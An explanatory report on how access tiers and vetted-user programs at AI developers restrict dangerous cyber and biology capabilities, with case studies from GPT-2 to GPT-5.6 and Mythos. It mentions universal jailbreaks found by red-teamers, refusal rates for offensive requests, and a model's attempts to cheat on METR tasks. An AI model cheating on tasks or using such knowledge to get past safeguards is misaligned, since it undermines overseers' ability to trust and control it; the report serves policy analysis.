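# How restricted access to AI models changes the risk from dangerous capabilities

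## What is an access tier?

An access tier is a set of rules that determine who may use an AI model, which version they may use, how much they may use it, and how their use is monitored. Developers of the most capable models now offer the same system under several tiers at once, mainly because some of its skills, especially in computer security and biology, are useful to criminals as well as professionals. Requirements range from joining an open waitlist to providing a passport, proof of employment, and a description of the work.

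The same underlying model can respond differently to the same request depending on the user's access tier. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives several side-by-side examples. In one, a user asks GPT‑5.5, a general-purpose model, to write working attack code for an already public software flaw, which security teams do to check that a repair holds. A member of the public gets a warning that the chat looks risky, or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for outdated versions. A security team that OpenAI has vetted gets the code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

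OpenAI then makes a harder request, asking the model to run the attack against a live machine (a test server in the demonstration). This time the model refuses the vetted team too. Only customers with a further level of access, to a variant named GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, can complete the task. OpenAI says it trained that variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. The levels therefore differ mostly in which requests the model will accept and from whom.

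### The basic terms

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable computers and can also alter it. If anyone can download the weights, the model is open-weight. With most leading commercial models, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers use the model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. General release means that anyone who signs up, and pays if asked, can use the hosted model without special approval. People also use "release" to mean making the weights available, which general release does not include.

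Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are built into the model by training it to refuse. Others surround the model, including classifiers (separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), monitoring, and account bans. A developer can remove one layer and keep another, and the effect depends heavily on which one it removes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced requests, such as ones for ways around a login check, models completed under different safeguards. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with all safeguards on. It completed 2.0% in a tier called Daybreak Blue, which removes the system-level guardrails, because the trained refusals were still there. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a variant that OpenAI retrained to refuse less and offers in a tier called Daybreak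 Red, completed 95.0%.

That test measures whether a model complies with requests, not how well it carries them out. OpenAI also designed it to bring out the Red variant's lower refusal rate, so the 2.0% figure doesn't show how Blue handles ordinary defensive work. Still, the gap shows that the term "reduced-safeguard version" is imprecise. It means a model offered to approved users with some refusals and blocks removed, and it fits both Blue and Red even though they respond very differently to these requests. The practice continues with newer models. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, directs security teams to the same Daybreak program.

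Two more terms are needed to explain why developers use access tiers. A capability is dual use if it serves both protection and attack. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies the term to all of cybersecurity, since the same skill finds flaws for defenders to fix and for intruders to exploit. Uplift is the help a model gives a misuser beyond what other available tools already give. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names internet search engines as one such tool. A model can therefore stop providing uplift without changing, if something equally good becomes freely available elsewhere.

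### Structured access

Much of the theory behind tiers comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the means to copy or alter it. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order. Customers receive the DNA but not the machine that prints it, so the laboratory can screen each order for anything that might go into a weapon.

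Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and it can write essays or sort images when it runs on the right computer. At the time, AI researchers debating how to publish responsibly mostly asked which information to withhold. Shevlane thought they should ask how to let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone into only certain rooms of a building.

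Withholding part of the information works for facts, as when a hospital publishes some of its data and keeps the rest private. Shevlane argues that it works badly for know-how, because a user has either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for any purpose, good or bad.

DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019, is an example. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Some users then couldn't generate any text, while others found substitute code online and could use the full chatbot, including its offensive output. Shevlane allows that people persistent enough to look for the code may be more responsible on average, but this is a crude filter, since it selects users by effort and the researchers were worried about intentions.

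Published information has two further drawbacks: the publisher cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on. The first drawback is serious because nobody forecasts the effects of a new technology well. Shevlane's shorter summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear. A developer that has kept the weights can still restrict what the model does or switch it off.

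A developer can restrict access with two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purposes, and which of its abilities they can use. They can be built into the software or into the procedure for granting access. For instance, to keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or reject applicants who want the model for that purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. They include keeping the weights and training code private, protecting the servers against theft, and limiting the number of queries to hinder distillation, which is training one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities.

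The first set of controls depends on the second, because a user who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals. Shevlane therefore calls AI dual use on two levels: a model can do harm directly, and someone can convert a harmless model into a harmful one. Developers can lock software that runs on a customer's own machine by encrypting the weights or making them break when altered, but Shevlane expects that to be "an uphill struggle" and treats the cloud service as the normal case.

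In these terms, a tier is mostly a procedural use control. In OpenAI's example, a defender and a thief could request attack code in the same words, so a classifier alone cannot distinguish them. A provider that wants to serve one and refuse the other has to know something about the person asking.

An obvious objection to restricting access is that it gives a great deal of power to the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no say in how everyone else does. Both points seem right, but the first describes only a possibility. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal of October 2026, observes that the established schemes all leave the decision to the developer, and would have regulators run the tiers instead. Anthropic has taken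 a step in that direction. The help page for its tiers, *Cyber Verification Program*, says that the company reviews applications for the most permissive tier together with the US government.

### From fully closed to fully open

Structured access is one region on a longer range of options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels, based on the ways developers had announced and shared systems from 2018 to 2022:

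- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer (or outside one group within it) can use the system;
- gradual or staged release, as when OpenAI brought out its GPT‑2 language model in four sizes over nine months of 2019;
- hosted access, where people type into a page or app and read the result;
- cloud or API access, which lets outsiders do more research while the provider tracks activity and limits its rate;
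- downloadable, where users get the weights but perhaps not the training data;
- fully open, with every component public.

Toward the open end, outsiders can study a system more thoroughly and the developer has less control over it. For this reason, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. It places what people usually call open-source release in the last two levels, provided that anyone may download the system.

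Solaiman treats gating, which means selecting who gets access, as a separate choice from the form in which a model is released. A developer can gate a hosted page, an API or a download. Gating works best on hosted pages and APIs, where the developer can revoke access later. It is unreliable for downloads, since an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague. Almost everything called an access tier is a gate, or a set of limits, on a hosted model or an API.

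Staged release doesn't fit well on the list because it describes timing, while the other entries describe where the model runs. A developer can stage any of them. Shevlane does not count GPT‑2 as structured access because the smaller versions were worse at every task, including harmless ones, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it.

*Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper that Solaiman also worked on, adds that resources and ease of use affect who can use a system in practice, as do the formal terms of release. Weights are of little use to someone without the hardware to run them, and a simple chat window can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model.

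### Five kinds of tier

Access tiers can be compared on five properties: who gets access, which version of the model they get, how much they may use it, what the provider can see, and whether the provider can revoke access. These distinguish tiers better than a single scale from closed to open, which is too coarse for comparing arrangements near the middle. The table gives the typical form of each tier.

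| Tier | Who gets in | Which version | How much use | What the provider can see | Can it revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open waitlist | Anyone who signs up, in order or in batches, with no check of purpose | Usually the one meant for general release | Ordinary limits, sometimes tighter while capacity is short | Requests and answers, tied to an account | Yes, but the person may sign up again |
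| Closed beta | People or firms the developer picks | An unfinished or not yet public version | Set for the test, which has an end | Requests and answers, plus the testers' own reports | Yes, and access normally lapses when the test ends |
| Vetted-user program | Applicants who pass a check of identity, employer and purpose | Often a reduced-safeguard version | Approved purposes only, sometimes with a cap on users | Requests and answers, usually stored, tied to a verified identity | Yes, for one user or a whole organization |
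| Rate-limited API | Anyone with an account and a means of payment | The general version, safeguards on | A cap on requests or spending over a set time | Requests and answers, tied to a key or account | Yes, key by key |
| Organization-only sales | Companies, agencies and universities under contract, no private individuals | The general version or a special one | Whatever the contract allows | Sometimes little, if the contract limits storage | Yes, for the whole organization at once |

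Real programs combine these. Anthropic has run three cyber tiers since October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals and organizations and has no default limit on users. Red Team Access, for people who carry out authorized attacks, is open only to organizations and allows each up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows up to 25. The upper two tiers therefore combine user vetting with organization-only sales, and they limit the number of users, whereas an API would limit requests. Such programs can also include closed betas. For example, OpenAI gave a group of trusted customers early access to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber.

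How much the provider can see varies even within one program. Anthropic requires members of its cyber tiers to let it retain data so that it can watch for misuse, but an organization that already holds an exemption for certain models may use the program internally with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the customer's requests and answers. OpenAI does not grant zero data retention by default to members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for vetted defenders. It also forbids them to resell their access or build it into products for their own customers, and it keeps some safeguards on for everyone.

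A provider can revoke access to one tier and leave another open, though the decision isn't always the provider's. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended both versions of its newest model, the public Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was limited to vetted users. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that the US Commerce Secretary allowed vetted defenders to regain access while a government order kept the public version restricted. Anthropic has since restored both.

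A model can be publicly available even though safeguards restrict what people can use it for. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, Fortune (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, against 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra still answered the other 8.5%, and its stricter safeguards may also block someone who only wants to patch a flaw.

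### Three effects to compare

Misuse exposure is how much dangerous capability reaches people who would use it for harm. It depends on how many of these people have access and how much the version they can use helps them cause harm. A vetted program may give a few hundred people a lightly guarded model, while a general release gives millions of people a heavily guarded one. We can't tell which creates more misuse exposure from the number of users alone.

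Evaluation depth is how much of a model outsiders can examine, with what information and for how long. At the shallowest level, they type requests and read answers. Shevlane suggested giving researchers deeper access without releasing the weights. They could send in analysis code and get back the results, log in with more access than paying customers have, or study copies saved at earlier stages of training. Someone who can test only the public version learns how well its safeguards hold, but may learn little about what the model can do without them.

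Leakage occurs when access, weights or capabilities reach people outside the approved group. In the mildest case, an approved user shares a password or a screen, which Solaiman notes a developer cannot fully monitor. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Distillation copies capabilities without copying the weights. A count of leaks means little unless we know what leaked, because a provider can close a shared account but cannot recall a copied file.

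The last two effects can conflict. When a developer gives outside researchers more access to a model's inner workings, it may also reveal more to someone trying to rebuild the model. Shevlane left open how detailed researchers' access could be, whether it would extend to single neurons or only to the broader activity of whole layers.

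## Do waitlists and closed betas reduce risk or only delay it?

A waitlist by itself only delays misuse. It reduces total misuse if the developer improves the safeguards while people wait, or if everyone else uses the time to prepare. A closed beta can keep misusers out while it lasts, but a developer that admits only people it trusts will see little misuse to learn from.

An open waitlist limits how fast people get access but doesn't screen them, so a fraudster who signs up on Monday gets in before a teacher who signs up on Tuesday. In a closed beta, the developer chooses the users, usually people it already knows or people likely to send back useful reports, such as large customers and companies that build products on the model. That excludes most criminals, although testers have sometimes passed their access on.

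Suppose a model will eventually have 50,000 users and 1 in 1,000 of them is a misuser. If the developer admits 1,000 people a week, about one misuser gets access each week, and all 50 have it after 50 weeks. Without a waitlist, the same 50 would have had access from the first day. The waitlist therefore shortens their total time with access, measured in misuser-weeks (one misuser with access for one week).

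| | Everyone admitted in week 1 | 1,000 admitted each week |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers admitted by week 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Misuser-weeks in the first 10 weeks | 500 | 55 |
| Misuser-weeks in the first 50 weeks | 2,500 | 1,275 |

Suppose the developer finds a fix after ten weeks that stops all the misusers. With the waitlist, they had a combined 55 weeks of unhindered access instead of 500, a cut of 89%. If the developer never finds a fix, the waitlist halves their access in the first year and does nothing afterward. So nearly all of the lasting benefit depends on what the developer learns and changes in the meantime.

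### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a text generator that is very weak by today's standards. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. It therefore released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, and followed with versions of 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion over nine months. Some researchers saw this as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

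OpenAI's public release of GPT-2 had no waitlist, and anyone could download each of the four versions as it came out, but a closed beta ran alongside it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI gave four research institutions early use of the larger models, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell showed people hand-picked fake news stories generated by the models. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the middle two, which suggested, before the last release, that the final step would add less credibility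 than the one before it.

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement. They concluded that less skilled people posed a less immediate threat than they had thought.

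They acknowledged that this method could miss skilled groups, such as those working for governments, which don't discuss their plans on public forums. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The admission matters more than the finding because, once people had downloaded the weights, OpenAI could not see what they did with them.

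OpenAI also did not control how long the delay would last. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently rebuilt the model, and the Brown group published its version.

OpenAI could not add safeguards to GPT-2 once people had the file on their own machines. Instead, it published samples of the model's output in May 2019 and, with the final release, a detector that recognized text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues noted that the detector could also help people evade detection. They hoped the staged release would mainly give researchers and the public time to adjust.

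### Three hosted services, 2020 to 2023

The next three cases are also historical, but each model ran on its developer's own servers, so the developer could monitor use and change the rules.

OpenAI released its GPT-3 language model in a private beta in June 2020. Developers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each app built on the model before it could go live. In a March 2022 retrospective, the company wrote that it had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, but the misuse it encountered included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It adjusted its detection and response to match. OpenAI had dropped the waitlist in November 2021, saying that progress on safeguards made this possible. By then, the safeguards included a content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably.

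OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator, to a small group of trusted users in April 2022. By May 18 they had made over 3 million images. Automated checks had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Fewer than 1 in 6,000 of those images were therefore confirmed violations. OpenAI improved its text filters, tuned its detection system and began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. In July it announced that it would invite a million people within weeks, and in September it removed the waitlist. The low violation rate in May came from a small, hand-picked group, so OpenAI needed later data to know whether it held for the public.

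Microsoft launched Bing Chat on February 7, 2023, with a waitlist that more than a million people joined in two days. Within about a week, testers were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, argued about facts or declared its love. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and on February 17 it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It then gradually loosened the limits and opened the preview to everyone in May. This is the clearest success of the three, though the fault was easy to catch because it appeared in ordinary conversation and the people who saw it had good reason to publish it. Misuse is harder to catch this way, because someone who gets help with a crime does not post the transcript.

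### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI for a closed beta of GPT‑5.6, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that the request came from the White House offices in charge of cybersecurity and science policy, and that officials acted because GPT‑5.6 had capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. Earlier that month a government order had led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

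The preview began on June 26. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that about 20 customers took part and that OpenAI had not named any of them when it began. Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Publicly, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) stated more mildly that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government.

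OpenAI complied with the arrangement but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the preview as the fastest route to a wide release. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, told reporters that officials were choosing who got access without any law, process or oversight.

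The preview lasted 13 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration then approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. General release followed on July 9.

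OpenAI said beforehand that it wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), says that trusted partners helped to "pressure-test defenses", but does not give the number of attempted misuses or the rate of wrongly blocked requests. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), which did not report what the changes were.

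OpenAI published a safety document, called a system card, at the start of the preview and another at the end, so some of the numbers can be compared. One is the cyber monitor's recall, meaning the share of dangerous examples it caught in a deliberately hard test set. Recall was 81.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from June, and 80.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July. The biology figure was 94.8% in both. OpenAI's best-documented repair also came before the preview. The June card already reports that the strongest universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated testing (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of harmful tasks) fell from a 10% success rate to zero.

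OpenAI does seem to have tightened Sol's cyber safeguards during those 13 days. The July card lists among its main points that they block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and it describes this as a more conservative approach. The June card's list has no such point. But because the comparison is with older models, it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards between the two cards, or whether customers, officials or hired testers prompted the change.

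Any reduction in risk may well have come from the hired testers. Four private firms had been attacking the safeguards since June 3, more than three weeks before the preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. These testers saw more of how the safeguards worked than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones. This testing did not require giving the model to 20 customers.

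### When gradual release works

The argument for gradual release is that testing before launch misses problems, such as the use of GPT-3 by spammers. Test results can also be inconclusive, as they were for GPT‑5.6 Sol. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which Sol fails half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number reliable. OpenAI responds to such uncertainty with what it calls iterative deployment. It starts with conservative safeguards and adjusts them as it learns from real use where they are too loose or too strict.

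A closed beta can help a developer prevent later misuse only if the developer can detect misuse during the beta. Bing Chat's insults were obvious, but requests for attack code are harder to judge because defenders make them too. A monitor that misses a fifth of the dangerous examples in a test will also miss some in use. A beta in which no misuse is detected is therefore weak evidence that wider release would be safe. If 1 user in 1,000 is a misuser, a developer needs to admit about 3,000 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including even one misuser. If its monitoring detects only one misuser in ten, it needs about 30,000 users to have the same chance of detecting one.

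The twenty organizations in the preview may have many employees, but those employees are far from a random sample of users. Some people had tried GPT‑5.6 even before the official preview, including the head of an AI design company, who wrote at launch of having tested it for months. Such users can usefully report when a safeguard blocks honest work, which OpenAI gave as a purpose of the preview, but they can't show what a determined criminal will try. As a closed beta gets better at screening out misusers, the developer learns less about them and has to pay testers to imitate them.

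*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed, as a partial remedy, that a neutral board choose who gets early access so that a wider range of uses comes to light. The board would also reassure testers who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The GPT‑5.6 preview gave an outside body a say over the list, but officials wanted customers they could trust rather than a variety of users. Users admitted from an open waitlist are more like the eventual public, especially if the developer draws names at random instead of admitting the most eager people first.

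The developer must also be willing to stop the release. In August 2019 OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, or findings from its partners, could change its plan to release the largest version. That was a real commitment, but it applied only to the next version, since the one already released could not be recalled. On the first day of the GPT‑5.6 preview, OpenAI announced that it planned general release "in the coming weeks". Solaiman wrote in 2023 that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. A thirteen-day preview is long enough to find a filter that blocks too much, but hardly long enough to see a criminal group adopt a new tool.

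In all five cases, the developer went ahead with the wide release. That may be because nothing serious turned up, or because competition made stopping too expensive. OpenAI argues that delay can also harm security, because attackers carry on with other models and established tools while defenders wait. That argument is strongest when attackers already have comparable models, but a waitlist also prevents less harm then.

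## How do programs for vetted users work, and whom do they let in?

Programs for vetted users accept applications from strangers, which most closed betas don't, and give approved users a version of the model that refuses less. Applicants prove who they are and where they work, describe what they want to use the model for, and agree to follow certain security rules. Anthropic and OpenAI run the two largest programs. At first, Anthropic invited a few dozen large organizations, while OpenAI verified thousands of individuals. By late 2026 the programs had become fairly similar, with the lowest tier open to applications from individuals and the higher tiers meant for organizations.

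### Anthropic: one model under two names

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. It gave the model to a group that included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Anthropic wanted this program, called Project Glasswing, to let the organizations behind the most critical software find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

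Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the first group had roughly 50 partners and explains how the company chose about 150 more, from more than 15 countries, in June. Anthropic looked for organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included power, water, healthcare and communications organizations, and many maintained software that other organizations and governments rely on. According to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

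These programs rely on a few vetted users to protect many people. If a company with access to the model fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never use the model.

Even so, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. It said that a general release required safeguards that were both strong and precise, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Its safeguards blocked dual-use cyber work.

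Anthropic seems to have managed this by accepting many false alarms at first. Its announcement of the next version, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reports that the new cyber safeguards interrupt an average coding session about 60% less often, and that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions than they did when Fable 5 launched.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and the same is true of their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is for vetted users. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable Claude model usually takes over, so the user often gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but redirects requests to write attack code or run a penetration test (a simulated break-in).

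The two versions perform similarly on other work. On a test of coding agents, Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

Two programs give users access to Mythos. The Cyber Verification Program originally offered a single level of access to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, while Anthropic reserved Mythos for Glasswing members. In October Anthropic replaced this with the three tiers described earlier, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members move into the top tier, Specialized Access, and do not need to seek approval again for current models.

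The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions, which left most researchers in those fields with Opus. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a program, developed with the US government, for using Mythos. Researchers can now apply. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a member of the cyber program still faces the ordinary biology safeguards.

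### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organizations. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, along with higher access tiers. The highest tier included GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a variant that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyze finished programs without their source code.

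In August, OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer blocks, for tasks such as studying malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and covers authorized attack testing.

Blue has become less useful as the models have improved. According to OpenAI's help page of late November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and some older models. On GPT‑6.2 Astra, the company's strongest general model, a Blue member gets the same safeguards as the public, and only Red reduces them. Blue works on the earlier GPT‑6 Astra, but only inside an organization that has Red approval. OpenAI says it is working to extend Blue to Astra.

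Access to Red has also become harder to get. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organizations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have access as an exception. The newest specialized model, GPT‑6 Cyber, requires a separate approval in addition to Red access.

OpenAI has a program for biology too, with approved uses that range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI asks organizations to confirm that they have policies on misconduct, channels for reporting it, and basic controls against misuse by their own staff.

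### How an applicant gets in

Admission has four parts: identity, organization, purpose and attestation. To verify identity, Anthropic asks the person applying for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18 and to pass its identity check, while enterprises may go through a review of the whole organization.

An organization applying to Anthropic gives its legal name, address and business registration number. An owner or administrator of its account must submit the application. The applicant then describes its team's security work and how the team will use the model. OpenAI asks similar questions and also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large contract does not guarantee admission.

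An attestation here is a formal statement that the organization has certain security controls. The requirements rise with the tier, as in Anthropic's program.

| Anthropic tier | Work it covers | Main things the applicant must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, studying malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity, a description of the work, login with more than a password | Two days |
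| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing attack code | A professional record, background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Attack testing of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Authority to test such systems, tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow, stricter device controls | None |

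The required proof of a professional record depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs only one item from a list, such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalog. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent work document or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers records it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

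Anthropic can reject even an honest applicant, because it also considers the laws an organization works under and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access. It is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Controls after approval

After approval, someone usually still has to turn on the new access. On Anthropic's enterprise and developer accounts, an administrator must assign it to particular roles or workspaces. At OpenAI, an organization must first enable Daybreak for chosen people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, each user then has a switch that is off by default. An employee writing ordinary software therefore keeps the standard safeguards.

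OpenAI also does not allow Daybreak in an organization's default API project, and Anthropic does not allow its program in the default workspace. A company that serves its customers through the default project is then less likely to give them the permissive version by accident. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets members pass access on to customers without a further arrangement.

Other controls protect against account theft. A criminal who could not pass vetting might steal a vetted user's login, for example with a fake sign-in page. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to have a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the account holder is present. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to add one. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because OpenAI wants a credential that nobody can copy. A member who removes the key can lose approval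 and must then repeat the identity check.

GPT‑6 Cyber also requires API requests to come from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen API key should be useless from an attacker's own connection. In Anthropic's developer console, members of the upper two tiers must turn off API keys and sign in another way. If an organization exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

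The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. OpenAI did not say in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to people it should have refused. Outsiders can also gain access through a partner's systems, as happened with Mythos Preview, which outsiders reached through a vendor on the day it was announced.

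### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's August test of advanced cyber requests, described earlier, also included the previous specialized model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Before August, then, even members with the most permissive model failed to get an answer to more than two in five of these requests. Security researchers complained of persistent refusals, so OpenAI retrained the next version. One sample request was for a program that gets past a Mac's password prompts to read browser data. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber agreed to write it, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber and both versions of Sol refused.

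These figures measure how often the models answer, not how much harm the answers cause. An answer may contain attack code that doesn't work, or go to a tester who uses it only on the employer's own machines. Red completes 95.0% of the requests, about 63 times as many as the public version, but that doesn't mean it is 63 times as dangerous.

By contrast, OpenAI's tests of skill had mixed results. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol with Blue access did best on a harder test of attacks on a browser component under the standard limit of 300 steps. Sol was also better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. The general model therefore already has much of the skill, and Red mainly makes the model willing to use it.

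The browser test also suggests that a Blue member can get more help with offensive work than the 2.0% figure implies, at least in a closed test environment.

Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5.1, isn't always its most skilled. On a test of cyberattack scenarios, Anthropic reports 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Opus 5.5 is generally available with its safeguards on. This helps explain why the Cyber Verification Program loosens the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet as well as offering Mythos.

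### A few partners or thousands of people?

The two companies publicly disagreed in April about how many people should have such tools. Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals access, while about 40 organizations were getting Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automating them over time.

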